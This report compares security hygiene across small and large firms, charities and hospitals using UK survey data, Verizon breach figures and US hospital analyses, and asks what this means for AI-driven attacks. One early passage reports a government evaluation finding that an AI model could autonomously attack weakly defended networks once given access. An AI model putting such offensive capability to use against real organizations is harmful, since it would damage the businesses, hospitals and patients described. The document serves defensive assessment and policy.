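# How security hygiene varies by sector and organization size, and what this means for AI attackers

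## Security hygiene and how organizations are compared

Security hygiene is the routine work that closes common weaknesses in an organization's computers: installing updates, requiring more than a password at sign-in, limiting who holds administrator rights, and keeping backups and logs. Organizations differ in how much of this work they do, what systems they run, and who looks after them. A dental practice may own ten computers and pay an outside company to maintain them. A district hospital may run thousands of devices, including scanners it expects to use for many years. A town council may keep housing and tax records on software that several generations of staff have added to, while a bank pays people to watch its network day and night.

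Whether an AI can break into a company therefore depends on the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides an example. The institute tested a model that the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. It concluded that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. The institute could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. How much the result matters in practice depends on how many real organizations have networks as weak as the ones the model could attack.

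### A small network and its parts

A dental practice with nine staff might have a computer at reception, one in each of its two surgeries, a server for patient records, a workstation attached to the X-ray machine, a router that connects all of these to the internet, and a cloud email service. Together these make up the practice's estate, which means all the computers, devices, software and accounts that an organization runs. The email accounts are part of the estate even though they run on machines in someone else's data centre.

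The X-ray workstation is a legacy system, meaning it is still in use although it is outdated and hard to secure, often because its maker no longer issues fixes. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the UK National Audit Office, adds that such systems are more exposed because few people still have the skills to maintain them and their flaws are already known. The practice keeps the workstation because the X-ray machine still works well and would have to be replaced along with it.

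Suppose an attacker gets the receptionist's password and signs in. The attacker now has a foothold, meaning access to one point inside the network from which to try to reach the rest. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, uses the word in this sense, and its *Initial Access* adds that a foothold may be short-lived because changing the password can end it. How far the attacker gets from there depends largely on hygiene. If the receptionist's account has ordinary rights, the server is up to date and the X-ray workstation is on a separate part of the network, the attacker may not be able to reach much else. If the account has administrator rights on every machine, the attacker can take control of them all with little further work.

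It also depends on whether the organization has active defenders, people who watch a network and respond to an attack while it is happening. The practice has none, and its IT company answers the phone only during office hours. A bank's team might lock the same account minutes after an odd sign-in.

An autonomous agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without human direction at each step. In the dental practice, such an agent could take over from the human attacker once the foothold exists. To measure an agent's ability without harming a real practice, researchers use a cyber range, which is a simulated network for testing attack or defence skills. According to *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, a range represents an organization's own network, tools and applications and connects them to a simulated internet. Its builders can model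 the dental practice or the bank, and they can include defenders or leave them out, as the AI Security Institute did in the ranges for its Mythos Preview test.

### The basics, as Cyber Essentials defines them

Security advice often recommends "the basics" without defining them. Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme dating from 2014, is a convenient yardstick. The government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, describes it as suitable for organizations of any size in any sector and reports that more than 215,000 certificates have been awarded. IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025) describes the scheme's target as the most common attacks, which is a modest aim. IASME and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, review the requirements every year.

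The scheme has five control areas. The table summarizes each area's aims and main requirements from the April 2026 standard, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), and gives one way the imagined practice might fall short.

| Control area | Aim | Main requirements | A failure in the dental practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Expose only safe and necessary services to the internet | Block unauthenticated incoming connections by default; replace factory passwords; keep the firewall's own settings page off the internet unless there is a documented need and extra protection | The router still has the password it came with |
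| Secure configuration | Reduce the weaknesses in a device's settings | Remove unneeded accounts and software; change default or guessable passwords; require a PIN, password or fingerprint to unlock a device | A guest account on the server is still open |
| Security update management | Leave no known flaw open when a fix exists | Use only software that its supplier still supports; install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days | The server waits months for someone to restart it |
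| User access control | Give accounts only to authorized people, with only the access their work needs | Approve new accounts and close old ones; use two-factor authentication where available, and always for cloud services; keep separate accounts for administration | The receptionist reads email from an administrator account |
| Malware protection | Stop known malicious software and untrusted programs from running | Run current anti-malware software, or allow only approved applications | Anyone can install a program from a website |

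Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides a password to sign in, such as a code from a phone. With it, the stolen password in the example would probably not have been enough. The rule about separate administrator accounts limits the damage when malicious software does get in. As the NCSC explains, such software usually runs with the rights of whoever opened it, so ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, can encrypt far more from an administrator's account than from an ordinary one.

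The 14-day rule applies to flaws that the supplier calls critical or high-risk, flaws that score 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale, and any update whose supplier does not state how serious the flaws are. The limit is a compromise, because the NCSC regards a longer delay as a serious security risk and accepts that a shorter one may be impractical. The rule is stricter for unsupported software, which the organization must remove or move to a separate part of the network that exchanges no traffic with the internet. The practice can therefore be certified with the old X-ray workstation still in use, provided it isolates the workstation in this way.

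Security hygiene includes more than this list. The NCSC highly recommends backups but does not require them. It calls keeping an inventory of devices a core security function but does not make it a separate control. None of the five areas covers logging or monitoring, although the AI Security Institute includes comprehensive logging among the basics it urges organizations to adopt. A certified dental practice could therefore lose its records to ransomware and have neither a backup nor any trace of how the attacker got in. An applicant may also certify only a separately managed part of its network, as long as that part includes the devices people work on and any cloud services that hold its data. A large bank's certificate may therefore cover a smaller share of its systems than a dentist's does.

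British officials think a list that the NCSC wrote with ordinary criminals in mind is also useful against AI. In a newsletter, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), summarized an open letter in which ministers warned business leaders that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale. The ministers added that these attacks often target the same weaknesses as before: unpatched systems, weak credentials and poor governance. The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) likewise recommends the fundamentals as the best defense against many "commodity attacks", which rely on widely available tools. The argument is sound, but it is weakest where an AI finds a previously unknown flaw, because there is no fix to install. In that case, it still helps to have firewalls, access rules, separation inside the network and somebody monitoring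 it.

### Controls, age, detection and attack frequency

Someone who calls hospitals or councils "insecure" may mean that their controls are weak, that their computer systems are old, that they would not notice an attack, or that attackers often target them. People often treat these claims as the same, but some can be true of an organization while others are false.

The age of an organization's systems is distinct from the quality of its security controls. A start-up with new laptops can have poor controls, such as one shared password. A hospital can protect a fifteen-year-old scanner well by keeping it on an isolated part of the network. Old systems make good controls harder to achieve, so old systems and poor controls often occur together, but a count of old machines doesn't measure how well their owner has contained them.

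Official definitions can blur the line further. The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, which dates from August 2026, deliberately rests on burden or risk and sets age aside. A public body must classify a system as legacy if it crosses the threshold on any one of seven criteria:

- it is out of support;
- its contracts or licences have lapsed;
- too few people have the skills to run it;
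- it cannot meet users' or business needs;
- its hardware is unsuitable;
- it fails minimum cyber security standards;
- it relies on another legacy system.

This definition of "legacy" is sensible for an official deciding what to replace, but it makes organizations harder to compare. A system that fails the security standard counts as legacy whatever its age, so a count of legacy systems mixes weak controls with age. Counts from before August 2026 also use earlier definitions, so a rise or fall across that date may be due to the change in wording.

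Detection is also separate from patching. A council might install every update on time but have nobody who reads the logs. An intruder with a stolen password could then stay for weeks, and the council would record no incident.

Attack frequency depends heavily on things outside the organization's control, such as how well known it is, how much money it appears to have, and how many of its staff have email addresses. It is also hard to measure, because the statistics generally include only the attacks that an organization notices and reports. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts on a bank, which notices 150, and 60 on the dental practice, which notices 10. If both report everything they noticed, the bank appears to suffer fifteen times as many attacks, when the true ratio is a little over three.

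### What each kind of evidence measures

No single instrument captures all four properties. Random-sample surveys come closest to a fair picture of the whole population. The main British one, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covered 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 schools, colleges and universities, interviewed between August and December 2025. It sorts businesses into micro (1–9 employees), small (10–49), medium (50–249) and large (250 or more). Its great strength is its coverage of smaller firms, which many other surveys miss because they include only organizations with IT or security professionals on staff.

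The survey can record only what the person interviewed knows or believes. Interviewers ask for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. In a dental practice that may be the owner, who believes the updates are running because the IT company said they would. The survey's technical report describes related problems. Respondents can count only the breaches they detected, and they may give flattering answers. DSIT also thinks organizations that have had serious incidents may be less willing to take part. Only 13% of eligible businesses completed an interview, compared with 27% in the last round before the pandemic. Estimates for small groups are also less certain. When half of respondents give an answer, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for businesses as a whole and 11.9 for universities.

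The survey also leaves out sole traders and all public bodies except those in education. The sample can include the bank, the dental practice or a state school, but not a public hospital or a town council. Comparing a council with a private firm therefore means comparing results from two different sources.

In a self-assessment, an organization grades itself against a checklist, usually for an overseer or a customer. Self-assessment is cheap, and an overseer can ask every organization it supervises the same detailed questions. But the organization has a stake in the result and may not know the answers. Before 2023 the UK government relied on this method for its own departments, and the National Audit Office judged the resulting data "limited and subjective". Computer Weekly reported that a government official later told members of parliament that "we were probably unrealistic in relying upon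 self-assessment".

Audits add an independent check to an organization's account of its own security. Under GovAssure, which the government introduced in April 2023, departments assess their important systems and outside reviewers then check the answers. This gives much better information, but only about a few systems. In the first round, 35 departments put forward 72 systems they had identified as critical, and reviewers assessed 58 of them. The scheme also excluded legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. The National Audit Office pointed out that the government therefore had no detailed assessment of the risk from its oldest technology, or of how well departments had isolated it.

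Outside scans don't require an organization's cooperation. A scanning company probes the addresses that the organization exposes to the internet and records which services respond and, often, which software versions they run. It can examine thousands of organizations in the same way on the same day, and the results don't depend on how optimistically organizations describe their own security. But a scan covers only what is reachable from the internet. A scan of the dental practice might find the router and miss the X-ray workstation, the shared passwords and the lack of backups. Scanners can also attribute an address to the wrong owner, especially when a small firm rents space on somebody else's machines.

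Incident counts record individual attacks, and can include the rare and very costly ones that DSIT admits are hard to measure reliably in a survey the size of its own. But an attack is counted only if someone notices and reports it. According to DSIT, most businesses that identify a breach do not report even their most disruptive one outside the organization, and the National Audit Office found some government departments reluctant to share details of incidents with other parts of government. The NCSC's figures are narrower still, because they cover only the incidents it helped to manage because of their potential severity. An attack that forces a hospital to cancel operations is hard to hide, so it is more likely to be counted than one on a dental practice that restores its files over a weekend.

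## Small firms compared with large firms

DSIT's survey offers the best test of whether small firms have weaker security than large ones, because its interviewers contact firms at random and ask them the same questions. Of the 2,112 businesses in the 2025/2026 round, 1,154 were micro, 507 small, 296 medium and 155 large. The research company Ipsos interviewed them, mostly by telephone. It included a larger share of medium and large firms than exists among British businesses, then weighted the answers to match each size band's actual share.

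The survey's estimates are less precise for large firms because the sample is small. When half of a group gives an answer, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points for micro firms and 8.5 for large ones, so a ten-point difference between medium and large firms could be chance. The averages for "all businesses" are weighted, and they almost entirely reflect firms with fewer than 50 staff. Of the 1,417,730 UK businesses with employees in the official count that DSIT uses, 81% are micro and 16% are small.

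### Controls by firm size

The table gives the percentage of firms in each band that told DSIT they had each practice in place. A dash means the survey's main report gives no figure for that band.

| Practice | Micro | Small | Medium | Large | All businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 43 | – | 79 | 90 | 47 |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | – | – | 56 | 73 | 34 |
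| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | – | – | 51 | 70 | 24 |
| Cyber Essentials certificate | – | 12 | – | 35 | 5 |
| Formal incident response plan | 21 | – | 57 | 76 | 25 |
| Formal policy on cyber security risks | 31 | 52 | 75 | 89 | 36 |
| Business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29 | 44 | 73 | 85 | 33 |
| Staff training in the past year | 14 | 33 | 54 | 84 | 19 |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12 | 22 | 30 | 48 | 15 |
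| External cyber security provider | 44 | 64 | 70 | 42 | 48 |

The official counts allow rough estimates of some missing figures. If 34% of all firms have a 14-day update policy, and about 60% of the 3% with 50 or more staff do, then about 33% of firms with fewer than 50 staff must have one (0.97 × 33 + 0.03 × 60 ≈ 34). The same calculation suggests that about 23% of these smaller firms have controls in all five areas.

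The gap is widest for work that takes staff time. Large firms are six times as likely as micro firms to have trained their staff in the past year, and four times as likely to have reviewed their suppliers. The gap is much narrower for basic tools. Backups are kept by 88% of all businesses and 90% of large ones. For up-to-date malware protection the figures are 81% and 93%, and for firewalls 74% and 93%. Many of these tools come with a computer, a router or a cloud subscription, so a firm can have them without thinking much about security. Two-factor authentication often needs someone to switch it on and persuade colleagues to accept it, and the gap there is large again.

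The figure of 24% for all five areas probably makes small firms look worse than they are. DSIT treats a firm as managing its updates only if it has a policy of installing them within 14 days. Only 34% of firms have such a policy, so no more than 34% could pass on all five areas. A nine-person accountancy firm whose laptops update themselves overnight may never have written a policy. It would fail this test, even though its laptops might be more up to date than those of a company that ignores its policy. Some of the difference between small and large firms is therefore a difference in paperwork, though the survey does not show how much.

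Survey respondents' jobs also differ by firm size. In micro firms, the person responsible for cyber security is usually a chief executive, an owner or another senior manager, and only 3% of respondents had an IT role. In large firms, 39% of respondents were IT directors, managers or technicians. Across all businesses, 18% of respondents did not know whether their firm held Cyber Essentials or a similar certificate.

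Large firms' answers can also make them look better prepared than they are. In DSIT's follow-up interviews, most organizations had some kind of incident response plan, but only a minority had tested it thoroughly. Someone at a large manufacturer described its plan as "not fully documented and has not been tested". That company could still count towards the 76% in the table.

Small firms slipped back on several measures after improving the year before. The share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, the share with a formal policy from 59% to 52%, and the share with a continuity plan from 53% to 44%. All three returned to about their level of two years earlier, so the improvement may have been partly due to an unusual sample that year. Over the same period, the share of small firms with a Cyber Essentials certificate rose from 5% to 12%. Pressure from customers may have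 helped, because 26% of large firms now require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers, up from 10%. Micro firms improved on some practical measures, such as two-factor authentication, which rose from 35% to 43%.

The last row of the table breaks the pattern, because hiring an outside security provider becomes more common up to medium firms and then drops. DSIT suggests that large firms rely on their own experts, while micro firms may be unable to afford specialists. Many smaller organizations use a managed service provider, an outside company that runs IT or security for many clients. Some told interviewers that they valued having cover outside office hours, and a medium-sized construction firm said its provider finds and fixes vulnerabilities. A firm's headcount doesn't show whether it has this kind of cover, and a 30-person firm that does may be better protected at night than a 300-person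 firm whose own IT staff have gone home.

Incident planning and reported breaches also vary by sector. Formal incident response plans are about twice as common in finance and insurance (53%) and in information and communication (49%) as among businesses generally. Yet 44% of finance and insurance firms reported breaches or attacks, close to the average of 43%, compared with 63% of information and communication firms and 31% of retailers and wholesalers. These comparisons are rough because the survey included only 101 finance firms and 81 in information and communication, and some of the differences between sectors may come from firm size.

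### Why large firms report more attacks

Larger firms have better controls but are more likely to report a breach or attack. In the same survey, 69% of large firms reported one in the previous twelve months, as did 65% of medium, 46% of small and 42% of micro firms. Richer charities also have more controls than poorer ones, but 57% of those with £500,000 or more a year reported a breach or attack, compared with 22% of those with less than £100,000.

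DSIT's question counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, which greatly affects the results. Of the businesses that reported any breach or attack, 88% reported phishing and 51% reported only phishing, which the survey defines as staff receiving fraudulent emails or arriving at fraudulent websites. A company is included in the 69% even if its only incident was a fake invoice that an employee spotted and deleted.

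Larger firms are more likely to report phishing, but the increase is smaller than their extra inboxes alone would predict. In the survey, 40% of small firms, 60% of medium firms and 63% of large firms reported phishing in a year. Suppose a small firm with 20 staff has a 40% chance of reporting it. If a medium firm with 100 staff were equivalent to five such firms with independent chances, its chance would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. For a large firm with 500 staff, the same calculation gives practically 100%.

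Headcount can therefore more than explain why large firms report more phishing than small ones. Filtering is probably one reason they don't report even more. A large company in administration or real estate told interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts a week, which its staff presumably never see. Some respondents may also consider an ordinary phishing email too trivial to mention.

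Attackers may also choose large firms because there is more to steal. The best evidence is the rate of impersonation, where a criminal poses online as the organization or one of its staff. It affected 47% of large firms and 12% of all firms, a ratio of almost four, while the ratio for phishing was below two. To pose as a finance director, an attacker has to find out who that is, and the effort is more worthwhile when the invoices are bigger. A large travel company told DSIT's interviewers about fraudulent callers who had researched one person for twelve months and "nearly got away with half a million pounds". But a company with a famous name and a public list of managers is also easier to impersonate, which may explain part of the difference.

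DSIT's explanation is that smaller firms may identify and report fewer attacks because their monitoring is less sophisticated. About 91% of large firms and 80% of medium firms use security monitoring tools or monitor what users do, compared with 48% of all firms. Firms that do neither may learn of an intruder only when something stops working.

Changes over time fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% in 2023/2024 to 43% the following year. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the main reason was that fewer micro and small firms identified phishing, while the rates for medium and large firms stayed high, at 67% and 74%. Small firms may have noticed less of the phishing they received. Criminals may instead have sent them less that year, although adding small firms to a bulk mailing takes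 little effort.

In the latest round of DSIT's survey, 19% of the businesses that reported a breach or attack had suffered a negative outcome, such as losing access to files or having money stolen, and the share did not vary with size. If small firms noticed only serious attacks, their share would be higher than that of large firms. This suggests that detection is not the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because phishing emails dominate the reports from firms of every size and intrusions that nobody notices are not reported.

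DSIT also estimates how many firms were victims of cyber crime, a narrower measure that helps to separate harm from nuisance because it leaves out attacks stopped by software. It found that 17% of micro, 24% of small, 41% of medium and 48% of large firms were victims, so the gap between the smallest and largest firms is wider on this measure. However, the measure still counts phishing emails that someone engaged with or that were aimed at that particular organization. Excluding phishing, 3% of all firms suffered hacking, ransomware, other malicious software or attacks that knock services offline, compared with 4% of medium and 6% of large firms. The figure for large firms was 15% a year earlier. The sample included 155 large firms, so 6% is about nine companies, and both the size of the gap and the fall are uncertain.

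For these more serious crimes, staff numbers mostly explain why large firms have good controls but are still attacked often. A large firm has at least 250 employees and a micro firm at most nine, so the large firm has at least 27 times as many people who could reuse a password or open the wrong attachment. Its rate of non-phishing crime is only about twice the average. Large firms therefore suffer far fewer of these crimes per employee, as one would expect if their controls work.

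The typical cost of an attack does not rise in line with firm size either. Among firms that suffered a negative outcome, the median cost of the most disruptive attack was £560 for micro and small firms together and £570 for medium and large ones. That is about £62 per employee for a nine-person firm and less than £6 per employee for a 100-person firm. The highest costs differ more by size. One in ten micro and small firms put the cost at £10,000 or more, while one in ten medium and large firms put it at £83,600 or more, though the figure for larger firms is based on only 47 answers. All the costs are respondents' own estimates, and many organizations do not track them.

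### Ransomware victims and the number of firms

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the US telecoms company, gives a much bleaker picture of small firms. About 96% of ransomware victims whose size was known were small or medium-sized, and the researchers conclude that ransomware affects small organizations disproportionately.

The study draws on almost a hundred contributors, including companies that investigate attacks, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers. Its latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. A breach here means that someone unauthorized definitely obtained data, so a phishing email that an employee deletes does not count. The study and the DSIT figures therefore mostly describe different kinds of event. Ransomware featured in 48% of the study's breaches, and the victims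 who paid a ransom paid a median of $139,875, far more than the costs that most firms reported to DSIT.

Verizon separates small organizations from large ones at 1,000 employees. Its small category therefore includes every micro, small and medium firm in the British survey, and many that DSIT would call large. The 96% figure groups a dentist with nine staff together with a manufacturer with 900.

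To know whether 96% is disproportionate, one also has to know what share of all organizations are this small. Imagine 100,000 organizations, of which 1,000 fall victim to ransomware in a year. On Verizon's figures, 960 of the victims are small and 40 are large. If 99% of all organizations are small, the 960 victims come from 99,000 organizations, a rate of 0.97%. The 40 large victims come from just 1,000 organizations, a rate of 4%. A large organization would then be about four times as likely to be a victim. The result depends heavily on the share of organizations that are small:

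| Share of organizations with up to 1,000 staff | Victims among small organizations | Victims among large organizations | Risk for a large organization relative to a small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 960 of 97,000 (0.99%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) | 1.3 times |
| 99% | 960 of 99,000 (0.97%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 4.1 times |
| 99.5% | 960 of 99,500 (0.96%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 8.3 times |

British counts suggest that the first row is too low. According to DSIT, about 97% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than 50. Most of the remaining 3% probably have fewer than 1,000, which would put the true share above 99%. The British figures are only a rough guide, because Verizon's victims come from many countries and include public bodies. But small firms vastly outnumber large ones in other countries too, so the 96% is not evidence that a small firm runs a higher risk than a large one.

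The table does not prove that large organizations run a higher risk. Verizon knew the victim's size in only 7,619 of 22,625 breaches, or 34%, and these are not a random sample. It knew the size of 85% of the victims in wholesale trade but only 7% of those in public administration. Three types of attack account for practically all the breaches at firms classed as small, which leaves almost no room for accidents such as sending a file to the wrong person. Such accidents make up 8% of breaches in the whole dataset, and small firms surely have them too. The cases of known size may come largely from contributors who record only certain kinds of attack.

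Missing victims are an even bigger problem, since attacks on small firms are the easiest to leave unreported. If 99% of organizations are small, equal risk would mean 3,960 small victims for every 40 large ones, but Verizon's proportions give only 960. Risk could still be equal if Verizon's contributors missed about three-quarters of the small victims and none of the large ones, which is a lot to miss but possible.

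A random survey avoids this problem because it also reaches victims who haven't come forward. In DSIT's latest round, 7% of large firms said that ransomware had targeted their devices, compared with 3% of medium and 1% of micro firms. Small firms can still make up most of the victims because there are far more of them. By official counts, about 1,375,000 British businesses have fewer than 50 staff. If 1% of them face ransomware in a year, that makes about 13,750 firms. The other 42,500 or so businesses would add between 1,300 and 3,000, at rates of 3% to 7%. Firms with fewer than 50 staff would then account for between 82% and 92% of all those targeted.

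These rates are also rough. The 1% is rounded, and the 7% represents about eleven companies. The question also covers failed attempts, which a firm with good monitoring is more likely to know about. The true difference in successful attacks may be closer to the factor of two that the survey found for non-phishing crime overall. Still, two very different sources agree on the direction of the difference, and neither suggests that a typical small firm is more likely than a typical large one to face ransomware.

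Small firms may be less able to stop an attack once it has begun. In a 2026 ransomware survey by Sophos, a security vendor, 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 staff stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The difference is plausible but modest, and more than half of the larger organizations failed too. Sophos also has an interest in showing that attacks are hard to stop without help. The survey left out organizations with fewer than 100 employees, which make up at least 97% of British employers, so it can't show how a business as small as a dental practice would fare.

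Being small offers little protection, partly because of how attackers find their victims. Verizon describes many ransomware attacks as opportunistic, with criminals trying as many organizations as they can and hoping that some will pay. The small victims had an exploitable weakness in common more than an industry or level of revenue. In 38% of cases this weakness was a compromised password or other credential, and in 29% it was an unpatched flaw in an edge device, meaning equipment such as a firewall that sits between the internal network and the internet. Opportunistic attacks may also explain the higher rates at large firms, regardless of their wealth, because a company with thousands of accounts and dozens of internet-facing devices is more likely to have a weak one.

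### What a firm's size predicts

A firm's size is a good predictor of whether it has written plans, trains its staff and monitors its network, but a much weaker one of whether it will suffer a serious attack in a given year. In DSIT's figures, 94% of large firms and 97% of all firms reported no cyber crime other than phishing during the year, so predicting that a firm would report no such crime would nearly always have been right, whatever its size.

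Size is also an uncertain guide to how quickly a firm fixes known flaws. Verizon tracked software flaws that attackers have already used, as listed in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025, organizations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix. Verizon does not split these figures by size. But 73% of large British firms say they have a policy of installing updates within 14 days, and a median of 43 days suggests that firms often don't follow such policies.

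There is a similar gap between password policies and device settings. Some 96% of large firms told DSIT that they have a policy requiring strong passwords. Verizon checked the settings on devices and found that about 90% did not require passwords of at least 15 characters. That is a demanding standard, and a shorter password can be adequate, especially with two-factor authentication. Even so, a firm's policy is weak evidence of how a particular machine is set up.

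Weaknesses of this kind matter most after an attacker has a foothold. Verizon also examined maps of the permissions that link ordinary accounts to powerful ones. In 16% of the organizations, an intruder with a low-level account had roughly an 80% or better chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. Verizon does not split these figures by size either, but there is reason to expect problems in both small and large firms. A small firm may give everyone administrator rights for convenience, while a large one may have built up thousands of permissions that nobody has reviewed.

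The age of a firm's systems is even harder to guess from its headcount. DSIT's survey doesn't measure it, but the interviews include both large and small firms with old technology. A large manufacturer said it could not meet the Cyber Essentials standard because "our machines rely on old software". A small health and social care business said it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers. A five-person design studio that opened last year, by contrast, might have only new equipment. The age of a firm's systems probably depends more on what the firm does, when it bought its equipment and whether it can afford to replace it than on how many people it employs.

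## Hospitals and their older equipment

Hospitals are the clearest example of organizations whose equipment's age depends more on their work than on their size. A large teaching hospital may employ dozens of security staff and still rely on scanners, infusion pumps and laboratory machines that run outdated software. The machines still do their medical job, and the money to replace them could instead pay for nurses or beds.

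### How a scanner outlives its software

Suppose a hospital buys a CT scanner in 2016 and plans to use it for twelve years. The scanner runs on an operating system that its maker chose during design, some years before the sale. If the operating system came out in 2012 and its supplier issues fixes for ten years, the fixes stop in 2022. The hospital then has six years left with a scanner it cannot update in the normal way. A hospital that buys the same model in 2020 gets only two years of fixes.

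Hospitals tend to keep a device for as long as it is clinically useful, which is often longer than the maker supports it. MITRE described this mismatch in a paper for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. The paper defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats, so some devices are already legacy systems on the day a hospital buys them.

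Fixing a flaw takes several steps, even while the maker still supports the device. The hospital first has to learn about the flaw, perhaps from the maker, a government alert or an industry group. It then has to find out which of its devices contain the faulty software. If many makers use the same component, that can mean contacting each of them and assessing hundreds or thousands of devices. The maker has to develop a fix and check that it does not change how the device works. Finally, the maker, the hospital or a service company has to install it, depending on the device. On legacy equipment, installing a fix can frequently take more than a year, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Condition*.

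Probably only some security changes to a medical device need regulatory approval, as MITRE describes it, although SecurityWeek attributes part of the delay to a need for the FDA to validate every change. Even so, a hospital has much less freedom to change a scanner than to change an office laptop. *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative*, a 2023 analysis by the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that installing standard security software on some devices would void the warranty.

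Updating a device also takes it out of use. A hospital with one CT scanner can't switch it off for an afternoon without delaying patients or sending them elsewhere. HHS found that even scanning for vulnerabilities had disrupted older devices and directly affected patient care.

Besides buying the new machine, a hospital that replaces old equipment may have to pay to alter a room, change its network and retrain its clinicians. Leasing could make upgrades easier, but MITRE found that hospitals prefer to buy, because leases often cost more and give them less control. When a large hospital does replace a device, it may sell the old one to a smaller hospital that is less able to manage the risk. It is unclear how common this is, because MITRE found no reliable data on how many legacy devices American hospitals use.

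A US law signed in December 2022 requires makers seeking approval for new connected medical devices to plan how they will fix security flaws after the sale and to list the software each device contains. This should help future equipment stay secure for longer, but it does little for devices that hospitals already own.

### Separation as a substitute for patching

A hospital that cannot fix a device can try to stop attackers from reaching it. The main method is network segmentation, dividing a network into parts and allowing only certain traffic between them. The hospital might let its old scanner send pictures to the image archive and block all other traffic to and from the scanner. Intruders then have no direct route from a receptionist's account to the scanner, or from the scanner to the payroll system. Hospitals can also change factory passwords, watch for unusual traffic, and run antivirus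 software where the device's maker permits it.

Hospitals can rarely isolate a scanner completely, because doctors need its pictures in the patient's record. Every connection the hospital allows is also a possible path for an attacker. For example, someone who takes over the image archive can still try to reach the scanner. The maker may also need a connection to service the machine remotely, so a break-in there could spread to the hospital. Such a scanner would fail the Cyber Essentials rule on isolating unsupported software.

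Separation can also weaken over time. An engineer might open a connection to solve an urgent problem and forget to close it. A department might plug a new machine into the nearest network socket without the hospital's knowledge, and the hospital can't isolate a device it doesn't know about.

*Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking Study 2025* (Low and Walker, 2025) surveyed 69 healthcare organizations and insurers in late 2024 about their progress towards security goals that HHS had set for the sector. Segmentation had the lowest coverage of any goal, which the researchers link to its complexity and the heavy investment it can require. Healthcare organizations therefore seem to be weakest at the measure their unfixable devices depend on most. The security of medical devices also lagged behind other practices for the third year in a row, although fewer organizations answered that part of the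 survey.

### The 2023 analysis of American hospitals

The HHS analysis is now mainly of historical interest because its survey data date from 2021 and 2022. HHS drew on reports about attackers, conversations with 20 hospitals, and two surveys. The larger survey, from an association of healthcare IT executives called CHIME, covered 377 hospitals and had many yes-or-no questions. The smaller covered 59 organizations that run hospitals and measured how fully each had adopted several hundred practices, on a scale from no coverage to full coverage. Hospitals volunteered for both surveys and graded themselves, and HHS warned that the results might be too positive.

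According to HHS, 96% of hospitals said they were running end-of-life operating systems or software with known vulnerabilities, including on medical devices. This figure doesn't measure how much of each hospital's equipment is old, since a hospital with one unsupported server counts the same as one where half the computers are unsupported.

Hospitals have so many computers that even a small share of old ones would produce a figure like this. Suppose every hospital has 2,500 computers, each with a 0.13% chance of being out of support. The average hospital would then have about three old computers, and the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.9987²⁵⁰⁰, or 96%. The real average is probably much higher, partly because old systems tend to cluster in particular hospitals. But the 96% figure is compatible with anything from a few old computers per hospital to thousands.

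Hospitals' weakest area in the smaller survey was supply-chain risk, meaning the risk from suppliers and their products. The HHS summary says that only 49% of hospitals had adequate coverage of this risk, but a chart in the same document gives 49% as the average coverage score, so the figure may mean that the typical hospital had done about half of the recommended work. Coverage was only 30% for planning and testing recovery with suppliers, and 43% for checking suppliers through audits and similar reviews. These gaps matter for old equipment because a hospital often depends on the maker to repair it.

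In the CHIME survey, 86% of hospitals said they kept medical devices on separate parts of the network, but the figure in the smaller survey was 52%. The form of the questions may explain the difference. A hospital that has separated its new pumps but not its old scanners can truthfully answer yes to CHIME, but it would claim only partial coverage in the other survey. If so, most hospitals had begun the work and many had not finished it. In the smaller survey, the figure for routinely installing makers' fixes on medical devices was just 60%, so a lack of available fixes was only part of the problem.

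Security spending at large hospitals varied more than tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.75% of revenue, and two outliers spent even more. HHS adjusted these figures for security work that other departments handled. The range for medium-sized hospitals was almost as wide. HHS concluded that size mattered little to how these more complex hospitals invested, and suggested that their leaders' awareness and priorities might matter more.

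The analysis is much less informative about the smallest hospitals, because only four hospitals with 50 beds or fewer took part in the smaller survey. They reported covering 80% of recommended practices, compared with 74% for medium-sized hospitals and 69% for large ones. Four hospitals are too few to support a conclusion, and small hospitals with time to answer more than 500 questions are unlikely to be typical. Two of the four also said they used free or consumer email services. When HHS spoke with small hospitals outside the survey, staff knew little about how well protected their hospitals were, and thin or negative profit margins held back investment.

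CHIME's figures do not fill this gap, because it classed an organization as small if it owned just one hospital. A standalone city hospital with 800 beds would count as small.

### Counting devices as well as hospitals

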